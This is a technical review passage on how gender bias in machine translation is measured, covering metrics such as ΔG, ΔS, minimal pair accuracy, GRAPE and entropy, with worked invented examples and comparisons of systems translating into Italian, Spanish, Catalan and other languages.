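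Consider a system that translates 80 of 100 pro-stereotypical sentences correctly and 50 of 100 anti-stereotypical ones, a gap of 30 points. The software cannot read 20 translations in each group. The measured gap depends on which ones they are:

| Unreadable translations | Gap if they count as wrong | Gap if the study drops them |
|---|---|---|
| A typical mix of right and wrong | 64 − 40 = 24 | 80 − 50 = 30 |
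| All wrong | 80 − 50 = 30 | 100 − 62.5 = 37.5 |

Counting unreadable translations as wrong gives the true gap only if they are all wrong. If they are typical of the rest, the measured gap shrinks in proportion to their share, so a language with poor software appears to have less stereotyping. Dropping them avoids this but exaggerates the gap if they are mostly wrong.

The evidence suggests that some unread genders come from translation errors and others from the method used to read them. Kocmi and colleagues found that most unread genders came from translation errors, and the worst Czech system had 248 of them against an average of 90. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with a method that looks for known gendered words. They told ChatGPT which gender to use for each person and had a language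 model judge the Spanish translations. The judge rated 94.7 per cent of translations as correct where the word search had found a match, but only 79.9 per cent of the others. In *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, however, many unread genders probably came from fast_align's difficulty with German sentence structure rather than from translation errors.

In the same study, the choice reverses the ranking of two systems translating from German into Ukrainian. Google Translate scores 46.5 per cent and Microsoft Translator 48.2 per cent if unread genders count as wrong, but 66.4 and 62.1 per cent respectively if those sentences are excluded. These figures imply that the software could not read the gender in about 30 per cent of Google's translations and 22 per cent of Microsoft's.

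Manna and colleagues report that few studies give the share of translations whose gender could not be read. In their test of three language models translating into Italian, this share ranged from 9.4 to 12.8 per cent and was highest for the most accurate model. They count these translations as errors when measuring accuracy, but drop them when measuring which gender a model produces more often for ambiguous sentences. They also confirmed that their main conclusions would hold even if all of these translations were correct, a check any study can run.

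For GEST, it is easier to defend dropping sentences in which the rules find no gender. Most of them are neutral, and a neutral translation of "I am emotional" would be neither stereotyped nor wrong. Of the 40 gendered sentences that the rules missed, 75 per cent were masculine, close to the 81 per cent that Pikuliak and colleagues report for the annotated data as a whole, but 40 sentences are too few to be sure that dropping them has no effect.

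### Human annotation

Human annotators can consider the whole sentence, but they need rules for what to label. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) provides such rules for translation from English into Italian. In the English text, annotators use context to mark each mention of a person as masculine, feminine or ambiguous. In the Italian, they mark only words whose form shows gender. Numbers link each person's labels across the two languages.

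A sentence about women who think they are "overreacting" or "too sensitive" is translated into Italian with the adjectives "reattive" and "sensibili". Only "reattive" is labeled feminine, since "sensibili" has the same form for men. Another translation describes one person as both "asciutta" (dry, feminine) and "bravo" (good, masculine). Software that checks only one word per person would miss the contradiction. The guidelines also treat most personal names as ambiguous, and they label a masculine form as masculine even if the writer might have meant it generically.

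A trained linguist applied the guidelines to translations by two models, TowerInstruct and mBART. The results separate errors, where the translation contradicts the English, from choices the English leaves open. TowerInstruct made 8 errors, all of them masculine translations of women. Among people whose gender was ambiguous in the English, it made 215 masculine and 35 feminine. Because there was only one annotator, the study does not measure how consistently others would apply the guidelines.

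Even with careful annotation, evaluators still have to decide how to score neutral translations. Of the 1,023 people in the English sentences, 488 had no matching gender label in TowerInstruct's Italian translations, partly because Italian often omits pronouns. Rescigno and colleagues calculate recall by dividing the number of correctly gendered people by the total number of gender labels in the English, so a neutral Italian phrase for a woman lowers feminine recall as much as a masculine one does.

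### Language models as annotators

A language model can judge a translation without an alignment program or a separate analyser for each language. Pikuliak and colleagues tried ChatGPT for this in September 2023 and found it too erratic, especially in the smaller Slavic languages. A year later, Lee and colleagues had more success in Spanish, French and Italian. They gave a model the English sentence, its translation, and the gender a person in the sentence should have, and asked whether the translation was accurate.

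The researchers first tested the judge on human translations with known genders, using F1, a score that falls if the judge accepts wrong translations or rejects right ones. On sentences from TED talks, it scored 95.6 for Spanish, 93.2 for French and 96.0 for Italian. On a set that included sentences with several people, the scores were 95.5, 86.5 and 92.0. The lower French score came mainly from accepting translations with the wrong gender, which would make a biased system look better. On 200 machine translations into Spanish, the judge agreed with human judgments 93 per cent of the time. The study did not cover Russian or Ukrainian, where the older software has failed to read gender in some of the largest shares of sentences.

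*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) used language models to distinguish gendered translations from neutral ones, which the older pipeline often cannot do. Compared with human labels for 1,000 translations, GPT-4o's labels scored 0.92 out of 1 overall, with 0.96 for Spanish, 0.92 for Italian and 0.89 for both German and Greek. Those of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.85 overall. Both models date from 2024, so current ones may do better. Neither study tested its judge on Russian or Ukrainian, where the older pipeline has failed to identify gender in some of the largest shares of sentences.

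## Turning translations into a stereotype score

Once each translation has a gender label, researchers reduce the thousands of labels to a few numbers. The table below shows invented results for a system that translates sentences about six jobs into Italian. Each sentence has three versions, with "he", "she" and "they", and M or F shows the gender the translation gives the worker.

| Job | Stereotype | "He" | "She" | "They" |
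|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | Male | M | M | M |
| Farmer | Male | M | M | M |
| Developer | Male | M | F | M |
| Nurse | Female | F | F | F |
| Librarian | Female | M | F | M |
| Housekeeper | Female | M | F | Not found |

### Scores for sentences that state a gender

Accuracy is the share of "he" and "she" sentences whose translation gives the worker the right gender. The system gets five of the six men and four of the six women right, so its accuracy is 9/12, or 75 per cent.

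The gender gap, ΔG, compares performance on men and women. Stanovsky and colleagues define it as a difference between two F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false ones. For the masculine,

F1 = 2 × men translated as men / (all masculine translations + all sentences about men)

The system produces seven masculine translations, five of them correct, so the masculine F1 is 2 × 5 / (7 + 6) = 76.9 per cent. The feminine F1 is 2 × 4 / (5 + 6) = 72.7 per cent, and ΔG is 4.2 points. Subtracting accuracies instead would give a gap of 83.3 − 66.7 = 16.7 points. The F1 gap is smaller because the two women translated as men lower the masculine score as well as the feminine one.

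The stereotype gap, ΔS, is the system's score on pro-stereotypical sentences (men in male jobs, women in female jobs) minus its score on anti-stereotypical ones. The system gets all six pro-stereotypical sentences right but only three of the six anti-stereotypical ones, so ΔS measured by accuracy is 100 − 50 = 50 points. If each set is scored by the average of its masculine and feminine F1 instead, ΔS is 51.4.

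Accuracy includes some answers that are right by luck. The system is right about the female nurse, but it also makes the male nurse a woman, so it probably ignored the pronoun both times. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed minimal pair accuracy, which counts a he/she pair only if both translations are right. In this example, the developer, librarian and housekeeper pass, so the score is 3/6, or 50 per cent. A system that ignored pronouns entirely would get 0 per cent, and one that chose each gender at random would average 25 per cent. Three real systems translating into Italian scored between 6 and 38 per cent.

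### Scores for sentences that leave gender open

The "they" column shows which gender the system uses more often when the pronoun doesn't indicate one, so its translations can't be marked right or wrong. Manna and colleagues call this tendency prior bias. To measure it, they replaced the gendered pronouns in WinoMT with "they" and "them" and calculated the masculine and feminine shares of the translations, leaving out those where the software found no gender. In the invented data, four of the five readable translations are masculine, a prior bias of 80 per cent. The method treats "they" as leaving gender open, although a writer may also use it for a person who is neither a man nor a woman.

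GEST, the set of first-person sentences such as "I am emotional", separates the masculine default from stereotyping. Pikuliak and colleagues calculate the share of masculine translations for each of their 16 stereotypes. They call the average over the male stereotypes p_m and the average over the female ones p_f, and combine them in two scores:

f_m = (p_m + p_f) / 2

f_s = p_m − p_f

The masculine rate, f_m, is 1 if every translation is masculine and 0 if every one is feminine. The stereotype rate, f_s, is 1 if the system follows the stereotype every time, 0 if the stereotype makes no difference, and −1 if the system always contradicts it.

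The same arithmetic applies to the "they" column. All three male jobs are translated as masculine, so p_m is 1. One of the two readable female jobs is translated as masculine, so p_f is 0.5. This gives f_s = 0.5 and f_m = 0.75. The masculine rate, f_m, is lower than the prior bias of 80 per cent because it gives the two groups equal weight, while prior bias pools the readable translations, more of which concern male jobs.

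### The system that always answers in the masculine

The next table adds two extreme systems. One makes everyone a man, and the other follows the stereotype whatever the pronoun.

| Score | Invented system | Always masculine | Always stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| ΔG (F1) | 4.2 | 66.7 | 0 |
| ΔS (accuracy) | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Minimal pair accuracy | 50% | 0% | 0% |
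| Prior bias (masculine share) | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| f_s | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| f_m | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |

The always-masculine system gets every woman's gender wrong, yet it has a perfect ΔS of zero. Half of the sentences in both the pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sets are about men, so it scores 50 per cent on each. A low ΔS can therefore mean that a system uses pronouns well to determine gender or that it hardly ever uses feminine forms.

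Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, found this problem in their own English-to-Spanish system, which they had trained on 10 million sentence pairs from United Nations documents. Its ΔS was only 2.0, while the four commercial systems that Stanovsky and colleagues tested in Spanish scored between 15.0 and 23.2. The ΔS was low because the system defaulted to the masculine. It produced more than six masculine translations for every feminine one, and its accuracy was 49.6 per cent.

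Further training changed ΔS in misleading ways. When Saunders and Byrne gave the Spanish system extra training on sentences containing gendered words, accuracy rose to 53.0 per cent and ΔG fell from 36.7 to 24.3, but ΔS rose to 10.8. The system was using more feminine forms, so stereotyping could show up more in the score. In Hebrew, training a system on its own translations of such sentences lowered accuracy from 51.3 to 48.7 per cent and raised ΔG from 15.1 to 23.0, yet ΔS appeared to improve, falling from 26.4 to 20.9.

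Saunders and Byrne recommend reporting the ratio of masculine to feminine translations alongside ΔS. On WinoMT this ratio should be close to 1, and a very high or low value suggests that ΔS means little. They also note that a large negative ΔG or ΔS is as undesirable as a large positive one, because it shows that the system favours women or anti-stereotypical answers.

ΔG can also be misleading. The always-stereotypical system in the table has a ΔG of 0 because it changes as many men into women as women into men. Similarly, Microsoft Translator in 2019 had a ΔG of 0.0 in German but a ΔS of 30.2.

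GEST has the same weakness. The masculine rate also limits how large f_s can be, so Pikuliak and colleagues advise comparing stereotype rates mainly between systems with similar masculine rates. They also rank the 16 stereotypes from most feminine to most masculine for each system and language. The ranking shows which stereotypes a system translates with feminine forms most often, even if it uses few feminine forms overall.

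### The same symbol for different scores

Papers that use the same test set do not always use the same symbols.

| Source | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Stanovsky and colleagues | ΔG | Masculine F1 minus feminine F1 |
| Stanovsky and colleagues | ΔS | Pro-stereotypical F1 minus anti-stereotypical F1 |
| Saunders and Byrne | ΔS | Pro-stereotypical accuracy minus anti-stereotypical accuracy |
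| HALF | ΔG | Pro-stereotypical accuracy minus anti-stereotypical accuracy |

The last row is the most likely to cause mistakes. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) rates language models on 12 tests and gives more weight to uses where bias could do more harm. Its translation test uses 2,000 WinoMT sentences and seven target languages. *HALF* defines ΔG as the gap between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences and labels it "Bias" in the results. Most other papers call this gap ΔS.

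In Spanish, for example, Claude 4's reported score is 0.220, or 22.0 points. Google Translate's 2019 scores were 23.4 for ΔG, the gender gap, and 21.3 for ΔS, the stereotype gap. Claude's score is labelled ΔG but measures the stereotype gap, so it is more comparable to Google's ΔS, although that figure uses F1 and a larger set of sentences.

HALF also converts its raw results into scores between 0 and 1, based on how far each model is from the average of the eight models tested. A model's converted score would therefore change if the study included different models alongside it, even if its translations stayed the same. The raw gaps are safer for comparisons with other studies.

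GEST scores can be misread in a similar way, because Pikuliak and colleagues use the name "stereotype rate" for two scores. For translation, it is the difference f_s, which is 0 for a system without stereotyping. For language models, it is a ratio of probabilities, g_s, whose neutral value is 1.

### GRAPE: comparing the output with a chosen standard

A masculine share of 80 per cent shows a preference, but judging that preference requires a standard. Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Assumed Identities*, build the standard into a score called GRAPE, short for Gender RAtio ProbabilitiEs. For a gender g,

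GRAPE_g = (p_g − r_g) / r_g

Here p_g is the share of gendered translations that use gender g, and r_g is the share expected under the chosen standard. A score of 0 means the two shares match, 1 means the system uses the gender twice as often as expected, and −1 means the system never uses it. If the standard is equal shares of women and men, the "they" column above has a masculine GRAPE of (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6.

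The study's other standard is the actual workforce, based on European Union labour surveys for France and Greece. The choice of standard matters most in jobs dominated by one gender. Most systems in the study used the masculine for secretaries in more than 80 per cent of French translations, although more than 90 per cent of secretaries in France were women in 2023. Measured against equal shares, the masculine score for these translations is above 0.6. Measured against the workforce, it is above 7, because men make up less than a tenth of the occupation. The feminine score against the workforce is only slightly below −0.78, because no GRAPE score can fall below −1. A workforce comparison can therefore look extreme or moderate depending on which gender's score a study reports.

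To apply the score, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues needed texts about a wide range of jobs that did not specify the worker's gender. They searched more than 250,000 existing texts but found suitable examples for only 43 of the 436 occupations in an international classification, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the texts. Specialists in gender studies, social policy and sociology checked them. The resulting set, GAMBIT, has 9,805 short English texts, including stories, news reports and conversations.

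The researchers translated them into French and Greek with six systems. The table gives the masculine GRAPE score, measured against equal shares, for all jobs and for jobs stereotyped as female.

| System | All jobs, French | All jobs, Greek | Female jobs, French | Female jobs, Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M-100 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| NLLB-200, smaller version | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
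| NLLB-200, larger version | 0.66 | 0.58 | −0.19 | 0.14 |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 0.86 | 0.78 | −0.09 | −0.22 |
| Google Translate | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.92 | −0.23 | −0.04 |

A score of 0.92 means that 96 per cent of the gendered translations are masculine. All six systems overwhelmingly used masculine forms for male and neutral jobs and used many feminine forms only for female jobs, so their output shows both a strong masculine default and stereotyping.

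A score near 0 for female jobs probably comes from averaging some jobs that are almost always feminine, such as midwife, with others that are almost always masculine, rather than from a system alternating between "he" and "she" for each job. On average, the systems used a single gender in every text for 293 of the 436 occupations, and only about 30 occupations had a gender balance between 30 and 70 per cent.

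Measuring bias against the workforce makes languages harder to compare. Google Translate used masculine forms slightly more often in Greek than in French, but its score against the workforce was lower in Greek, at 0.72 compared with 0.89. These figures imply that men made up about 57 per cent of the Greek reference and 51 per cent of the French one, so the same share of masculine forms would look less biased in Greek.

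The study's results call for caution because the stereotype groups come from ratings published in 1975 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also identified the genders in the translations. In separate tests it labelled more than 98 per cent of jobs correctly in both languages, but those texts were also artificial. GRAPE leaves out neutral translations, which made up less than 15 per cent of the output on average.

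The models in the table date from 2024 or earlier. Murillo and colleagues have since applied GRAPE to translations from Basque into Spanish and French, using labour statistics for the Basque Country as the standard.

### Entropy: how firmly the system prefers one gender

All the scores so far use one translation of each sentence, which can hide how close the choice between masculine and feminine was. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* instead draws 128 random translations of each sentence from the system's probabilities and measures how much they vary.

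The measure of variation is entropy. If p_m and p_f are the shares of masculine and feminine translations, the gender entropy is

H = −(p_m log₂ p_m + p_f log₂ p_f)

If 64 translations are masculine and 64 are feminine, entropy is 1, the maximum. A split of 96 and 32 gives 0.81, and 128 translations of one gender give 0. An unbiased system should have low entropy when a pronoun indicates the gender and high entropy when the sentence does not specify it.

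Gender entropy examines only the noun, which can miss gender elsewhere in the sentence. For a Russian sentence in which a courier thanked someone, OPUS-MT, a family of openly available translation models, always used a masculine noun but sometimes gave the verb a feminine ending. The gender entropy was therefore 0. The study's main measure compares whole translations instead. It converts each one into a vector and calculates

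H = average over translations of −log(average similarity to all the sampled translations)

This gave 0.65 for the courier sentence. However, the measure also responds to changes of wording that have nothing to do with gender. To reduce this problem, the study compares versions of a sentence that differ only in the pronoun:

ΔH = (H with "he" or "she" − H with "they") / average of the two

ΔH should be negative, because translations should vary more when the English sentence leaves the gender open. For OPUS-MT it was −0.10 in Ukrainian and −0.08 in Russian, but 0.09 in Spanish and 0.20 in French, where translations varied more when the sentence specified the gender.

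The sentence "The mechanic called to inform someone that he had completed the repair" shows how this can happen. With "he", all 128 OPUS-MT translations made the mechanic masculine in all four languages. With "she", 43 were feminine in Spanish and 72 in Ukrainian, and some were feminine in French. With "they", every translation was masculine again. The Spanish entropy was 0.75 for "he", 1.64 for "she" and 0.74 for "they". The feminine pronoun conflicted with the stereotype and produced a mix of masculine and feminine translations, while "they" gave no gender cue to counter the stereotype or the masculine default.

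In Russian, none of the 128 translations was feminine, even when the source sentence used "she". Russian speakers often use a masculine job title for a woman and show her gender in the verb, so a masculine noun alone would not prove an error, but the study found no feminine constructions at all. The entropy for the "she" sentence was 0.00, the lowest possible value, because the system made the same error every time. Entropy measures only how consistent a system is, so it needs to be reported with accuracy.

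Entropy also does not show which gender a system uses more often. The study tested a version of OPUS-MT altered to weaken the link between job titles and gender. In Ukrainian, it made the mechanic feminine in all 128 translations with "she", which is correct. It also did so in every translation with "they", so the alteration had replaced one fixed choice of gender with another.

For sentences with a clear gender, the study uses a related score that measures how much more probability the system assigns to the correct gender than to the wrong one. Across 12 combinations of model and language, rankings by this score and by accuracy broadly agreed (rank correlation of −0.58, where negative means agreement). Much of the agreement comes from differences between languages. In both Ukrainian and Russian, the model with the highest accuracy had the worst score, though the accuracies were close.

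### Scoring translation quality by gender

Researchers can also compare the overall quality of translations about women and men. Using MT-GenEval's matched pairs, they score each translation against the reference of the same gender. A lower average score for women suggests that the system translates sentences about them less well.

When the source sentence doesn't specify gender, researchers can score one translation against both a masculine and a feminine reference. Suppose the output is "El doctor llegó tarde" (the doctor arrived late). All four words match the masculine reference, but only two match the feminine "La doctora llegó tarde". If the sentence had six more words that don't mark gender, the matches would be ten out of ten and eight out of ten. The output would still be masculine, but the gap would shrink from 50 to 20 percentage points. The gap in scores therefore depends partly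 on sentence length and on how many words the target language marks for gender.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* avoids penalising either gender in ambiguous sentences. Professional translators wrote a masculine and a feminine translation of 100 WinoMT sentences in each of Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian. The study accepts both as references when the English uses "they". It scores the output with COMET, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a translation.

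General quality scores are a poor substitute for a gender test. In the same study, OPUS-MT scored 84.9 on COMET for ordinary Spanish texts and M2M-100 scored 72.1. But M2M-100 had slightly higher gender accuracy, at 70.8 per cent compared with 68.0 per cent. Saunders and Byrne raised a German system's accuracy on WinoMT from 60.1 to 74.5 per cent, while its score on BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases match a reference translation, stayed at 42.7 on a general test set. Few sentences in that set depend on a choice of gender.

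### When the quality score prefers one gender

Quality estimators rate a translation using only the source sentence, with no reference translation, and can themselves be biased toward one gender. *GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them on pairs of translations that differ only in the worker's gender. Since the source leaves the gender open, both translations should receive nearly the same score.

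The researchers extended GAMBIT to three source languages (English, Finnish and Turkish) and 11 target languages, with 8,771 texts for each of the 33 language pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the translations. A later Claude model checked a tenth of them and judged that gender was the only difference between the paired translations in 87 per cent of cases for Icelandic and more than 90 per cent for every other language. Many of its rejections were mistaken.

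For each pair of translations, the study calculates the absolute difference between the estimator's two scores, and then divides it by the range of that estimator's scores:

difference (%) = 100 × |score of masculine version − score of feminine version| / (highest score − lowest score)

All ten estimators showed a statistically significant difference. For COMETKiwi22, an established estimator, the average difference was 0.01, or 4.1 per cent of its range. For the others, it ran from 3.1 per cent to 104.3 per cent, with UvA-MT the highest. An average difference cannot exceed the range of individual scores, so the study probably took the ranges from averages. The percentages are best treated as a rough guide to the size of each preference.

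Absolute differences do not show which gender an estimator scores higher, so Filandrianos and colleagues also calculated signed differences for each job. Estimators tended to give higher scores to masculine translations for ships' engineers and plumbers, and to feminine ones for fashion models, childcare workers and midwives. Averaged over the estimators, the ten largest masculine advantages were 15.4 to 18.0 per cent, while the largest feminine advantage was 7.2 per cent. A developer who used such an estimator to choose between candidate translations could therefore reinforce both the stereotypes and the masculine default. A researcher who used one to compare translations about women and men could mistake the estimator's bias for a difference in quality.

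The differences also varied by language pair, averaging 9.5 per cent from English to French and 26.1 per cent from English to Icelandic. Averages were higher from English than from Finnish or Turkish for most target languages, but much of this may be because UvA-MT, which had the largest differences, was tested only on English sources. For every estimator, the difference also tended to grow with the share of words that changed between the two versions, though only very weakly for some. A target language that marks gender on more words may therefore show a larger difference even if the estimator's associations between jobs and gender are the same.

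## Comparing systems on one language pair

When several systems translate the same sentences into the same language, differences in their scores cannot come from grammatical differences between target languages. The systems' ranking can still change with the metric or the test set, as it does for Italian, Catalan and Spanish.

### Six systems from English to Italian

In 2025, Manna and colleagues tested three dedicated translation models on WinoMT. The version of OPUS-MT they used translates only from English to Italian. They used a compact version of NLLB-200 with 600 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. mBART is a multilingual model that was first trained to restore corrupted text and then to translate.

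In 2026 Manna and colleagues added three language models with 7 billion parameters each. Llama 2 is a general-purpose model. TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on monolingual and translated text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase trained further on instructions for translation tasks. All six systems date from 2024 or earlier, so their results are more useful for understanding how the scores behave than for judging current systems.

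| System | Pro-stereotypical accuracy | Anti-stereotypical accuracy | Gap | Minimal pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 55.7% | 34.2% | 21.5 | 6.1% |
| mBART | 76.6% | 54.0% | 22.6 | 38.5% |
| Llama 2 | 64.8% | 40.1% | 24.7 | 13.1% |
| TowerInstruct | 75.9% | 49.7% | 26.2 | 36.7% |
| NLLB-200 | 74.9% | 47.3% | 27.6 | 30.2% |
| TowerBase | 65.2% | 36.6% | 28.6 | 12.3% |

OPUS-MT has the smallest gap and makes the least use of context. It gave the right gender to only 9.2 per cent of women in stereotypically male jobs and 34.1 per cent of those in stereotypically female jobs. It got both versions right in about 97 of 1,584 sentence pairs (6 per cent), and only about 17 of those 97 concerned a male-stereotyped job. Choosing genders at random would get both versions right in 25 per cent of pairs, which is also better than Llama 2 and TowerBase.

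OPUS-MT's gap probably looks smaller than it is because the scoring software counts a translation as wrong when it finds no gender in it. OPUS-MT failed on 22.7 per cent of sentences about men in male jobs, where both the stereotype and the masculine default favour the right answer. Most of those failures were probably translations the software couldn't read for gender. The three language models failed on 9.8 to 13.5 per cent of the same sentences, close to their known shares of unreadable translations. If failure rates match unreadable shares as closely for the other systems, dropping unreadable translations would widen OPUS-MT's gap to about 28 points and mBART's to only 24 or 25, and OPUS-MT would no longer rank first.

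Which of the two best systems does better on minimal pairs also depends on the jobs. mBART gets more pairs right overall, but about 62 per cent of them concern female-stereotyped jobs, while TowerInstruct's correct pairs are split almost evenly between female- and male-stereotyped jobs. For male-stereotyped jobs, TowerInstruct gets about 288 pairs right and mBART about 232, so TowerInstruct is better at producing both the masculine and feminine forms of words like "mechanic".

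TowerInstruct also does better than mBART on natural text. In the talks that Rescigno and colleagues annotated by hand, it used a feminine form for 104 of the 112 references to women that it marked for gender, compared with 88 of 113 for mBART. On WinoMT, mBART has the higher overall accuracy (60.9 against 58.6 per cent) because it is more accurate for men (83.2 against 72.9 per cent), although TowerInstruct is more accurate for women (52.0 against 46.5 per cent). In the talks, the two systems together turned only two references to men into feminine forms, so mBART had no advantage with men there.

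### What instruction tuning changed

The two Tower models and Llama 2 have the same size and design, so comparing them can show what each stage of training changed. The stereotype gap changed little, rising from 24.7 to 28.6 points with the extra training on text and falling to 26.2 with instruction tuning. Accuracy for each combination of gender and job changed much more.

| Model | Men, male jobs | Men, female jobs | Women, female jobs | Women, male jobs |
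|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 90.2% | 70.2% | 39.5% | 9.9% |
| TowerBase | 88.5% | 64.7% | 41.9% | 8.4% |
| TowerInstruct | 86.5% | 58.4% | 65.4% | 40.9% |

Instruction tuning raised accuracy for women in stereotypically male jobs from 8.4 to 40.9 per cent, but lowered it for men in stereotypically female jobs by about six points. The accuracy gap between stereotypical and unstereotypical jobs shrank for women, from 33.5 to 24.5 points, and grew for men, from 23.8 to 28.1. TowerInstruct is the only one of the six systems in which the job's stereotype affects accuracy more for men than for women. With a weaker masculine default, it more often translated male nurses and housekeepers as women.

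The prior bias results support this explanation. On the sentences with "they", Manna and colleagues found a masculine share of 85.3 per cent for Llama 2, 85.6 per cent for TowerBase and 75.2 per cent for TowerInstruct. They did not measure prior bias for the three dedicated models, so it is unclear whether TowerInstruct's default is weaker or stronger than theirs.

Manna and colleagues also examined attention weights, which control how much one token contributes to the representation of another. In one of the most responsive parts of the network, the weight on a feminine pronoun while the model translated the job title was 0.11 in Llama 2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Most of the increase came before instruction tuning, but the translations improved only after it. Manna and colleagues suggest that the extra text led the model to attend to the pronoun, and that instruction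 tuning led it to use that information. The evidence is correlational and comes only from pairs that the models translated correctly.

### A reversal in Catalan and Spanish

In *The power of Prompts*, Sant, Escolano and colleagues (2024) tested NLLB-200 (1.3 billion parameters) and M2M-100 (1.2 billion) on WinoMT and Gold BUG, the human-checked set of natural sentences. The gaps below are differences in accuracy.

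| Test set and target language | NLLB-200: pro / anti | NLLB-200 gap | M2M-100: pro / anti | M2M-100 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoMT, Catalan | 79.7% / 53.0% | 26.7 | 67.7% / 45.9% | 21.8 |
| WinoMT, Spanish | 89.3% / 58.1% | 31.2 | 73.7% / 52.5% | 21.2 |
| Gold BUG, Catalan | 66.9% / 46.9% | 20.0 | 67.4% / 41.9% | 25.5 |
| Gold BUG, Spanish | 71.5% / 48.8% | 22.7 | 70.3% / 46.2% | 24.1 |

On WinoMT, NLLB-200 is more accurate than M2M-100 on both pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences, but its lead is greater on the pro-stereotypical ones, so it has the larger gap in both languages. On Gold BUG, that lead disappears and M2M-100 has the larger gap.

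The most likely cause is the proportion of women in each set. WinoMT has equal numbers of women and men, while more than three quarters of the pronouns in Gold BUG are masculine. NLLB-200's advantage on pro-stereotypical sentences in WinoMT comes largely from women in stereotypically female jobs. Its feminine F1 on those sentences in Spanish is 89.8, compared with 68.7 for M2M-100. Gold BUG contains few such women, so this advantage has little effect on the results there.

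NLLB-200's stereotyping may also appear mainly in sentences about women. In the Italian results, the smaller NLLB-200 was 38 points less accurate for women in male jobs than for women in female jobs. The corresponding difference for men was 17 points. A test set mostly about men would make such a system look less stereotyped.

M2M-100 has a stronger masculine default than NLLB-200, with a gender gap in Spanish of 18.2 points on WinoMT, against 5.1 for NLLB-200. A masculine default reduces the stereotype gap on balanced sentences but increases it on a set that, like BUG, has more men than women. If Gold BUG has the same proportions as the full BUG set, a system's stereotype gap grows by almost 4 points for every 20 points by which it does better on men than on women.

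Scoring both systems on a subset of Gold BUG with equal numbers of sentences in all four groups would test this explanation. If it is right, the systems should rank in the same order as on WinoMT. Natural sentences may also differ from WinoMT in other ways that affect the two systems differently. The Spanish difference on Gold BUG is only 1.4 points and could be due to chance. The reversal is clearer in Catalan, especially with F1, which gives gaps of 13.6 for NLLB-200 and 23.9 for M2M-100.

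### One network for all languages, or one for each

Systems usually differ in training data as well as design. To isolate the effect of design, Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, trained two kinds of multilingual system on the same data, mostly proceedings of the European Parliament. One kind had a single encoder and decoder for all languages, and the other had a separate encoder and decoder for each language. They trained each kind once with English, German, Spanish and French, and once with Russian added. The table shows the results for translation from English to Spanish.

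| Design and training languages | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, without Russian | 51.7% | 24.8 | 5.5 |
| Separate, without Russian | 54.2% | 20.7 | 7.6 |
| Shared, with Russian | 44.8% | 43.4 | 6.8 |
| Separate, with Russian | 57.9% | 14.6 | 21.5 |

The separate design has higher accuracy and a smaller gender gap than the shared one, but a larger stereotype gap. Costa-jussà and colleagues attribute the shared system's smaller stereotype gap to its low accuracy on both stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, which went with a strong preference for masculine forms.

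One test of why the designs differed used a simple classifier to predict the person's gender from the encoder's vectors for the job title and for the word "the" in front of it. "The" has no gender in English, so any gender information in its vector must come from the rest of the sentence. The classifier did better with the separate encoders. For most language pairs, the first decoder layer of the separate system also spread its attention more evenly over the source sentence, which would help the system use a distant pronoun.

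The results do not show that sharing always increases bias. For translation into Russian, the shared system was slightly more accurate, though both did badly. The separate design also gives each language its own encoder and decoder, so its advantage may come from greater capacity. Adding Russian to the training languages changed the shared system's gender gap in Spanish by almost 19 points, more than the difference between the two designs without Russian. Comparing the designs on only one set of training languages could therefore give a misleading estimate of the effect of sharing.

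### Language models against dedicated systems

Sant and colleagues found that general language models did worse than dedicated translation systems on WinoMT. Three language models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, given five example translations, were accurate in 49.3 to 53.4 per cent of cases in Spanish. M2M-100 reached 57.9 per cent, NLLB-200 67.2 per cent and Google Translate 70.9 per cent.

The ranking changes on MuST-SHE, a set of sentences from TED talks in which names, pronouns and other words can indicate gender. In Catalan, Llama 2 chose the right gendered words in 91.1 per cent of cases, ahead of Google Translate at 89.5 per cent and M2M-100 at 84.4 per cent. Only NLLB-200 did better, at 93.3 per cent. On WinoMT in Catalan, Llama 2 was 3.5 points behind M2M-100. A model can evidently handle gender well in talks and still have trouble with WinoMT's sentences, which contain two workers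 and one pronoun.

A larger language model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, came closer to NLLB-200. Sánchez and colleagues compared it with the 3-billion-parameter NLLB-200 on a part of Gold BUG with up to 90 sentences in each of the four groups. Each system was more accurate in three of the six target languages, always by less than three points. Sampling error with at most 360 sentences is about five points either way, so these results are no reason to prefer either system. Type of model is also a poor guide to the Italian results, where mBART and NLLB-200 both did better than Llama 2, and TowerInstruct came between them on minimal pairs.

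Llama 2 dates from 2023, and there are fewer results for later models. The HALF study of 2025 found a gap of 22.0 points for Claude 4 in Spanish. This is close to the 22.9 points for Google Translate calculated from Sant and colleagues' figures a year earlier, although the two tests used different numbers of sentences. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* found that the one language model it tested did better than five widely used translation systems, but it tested translation from German.

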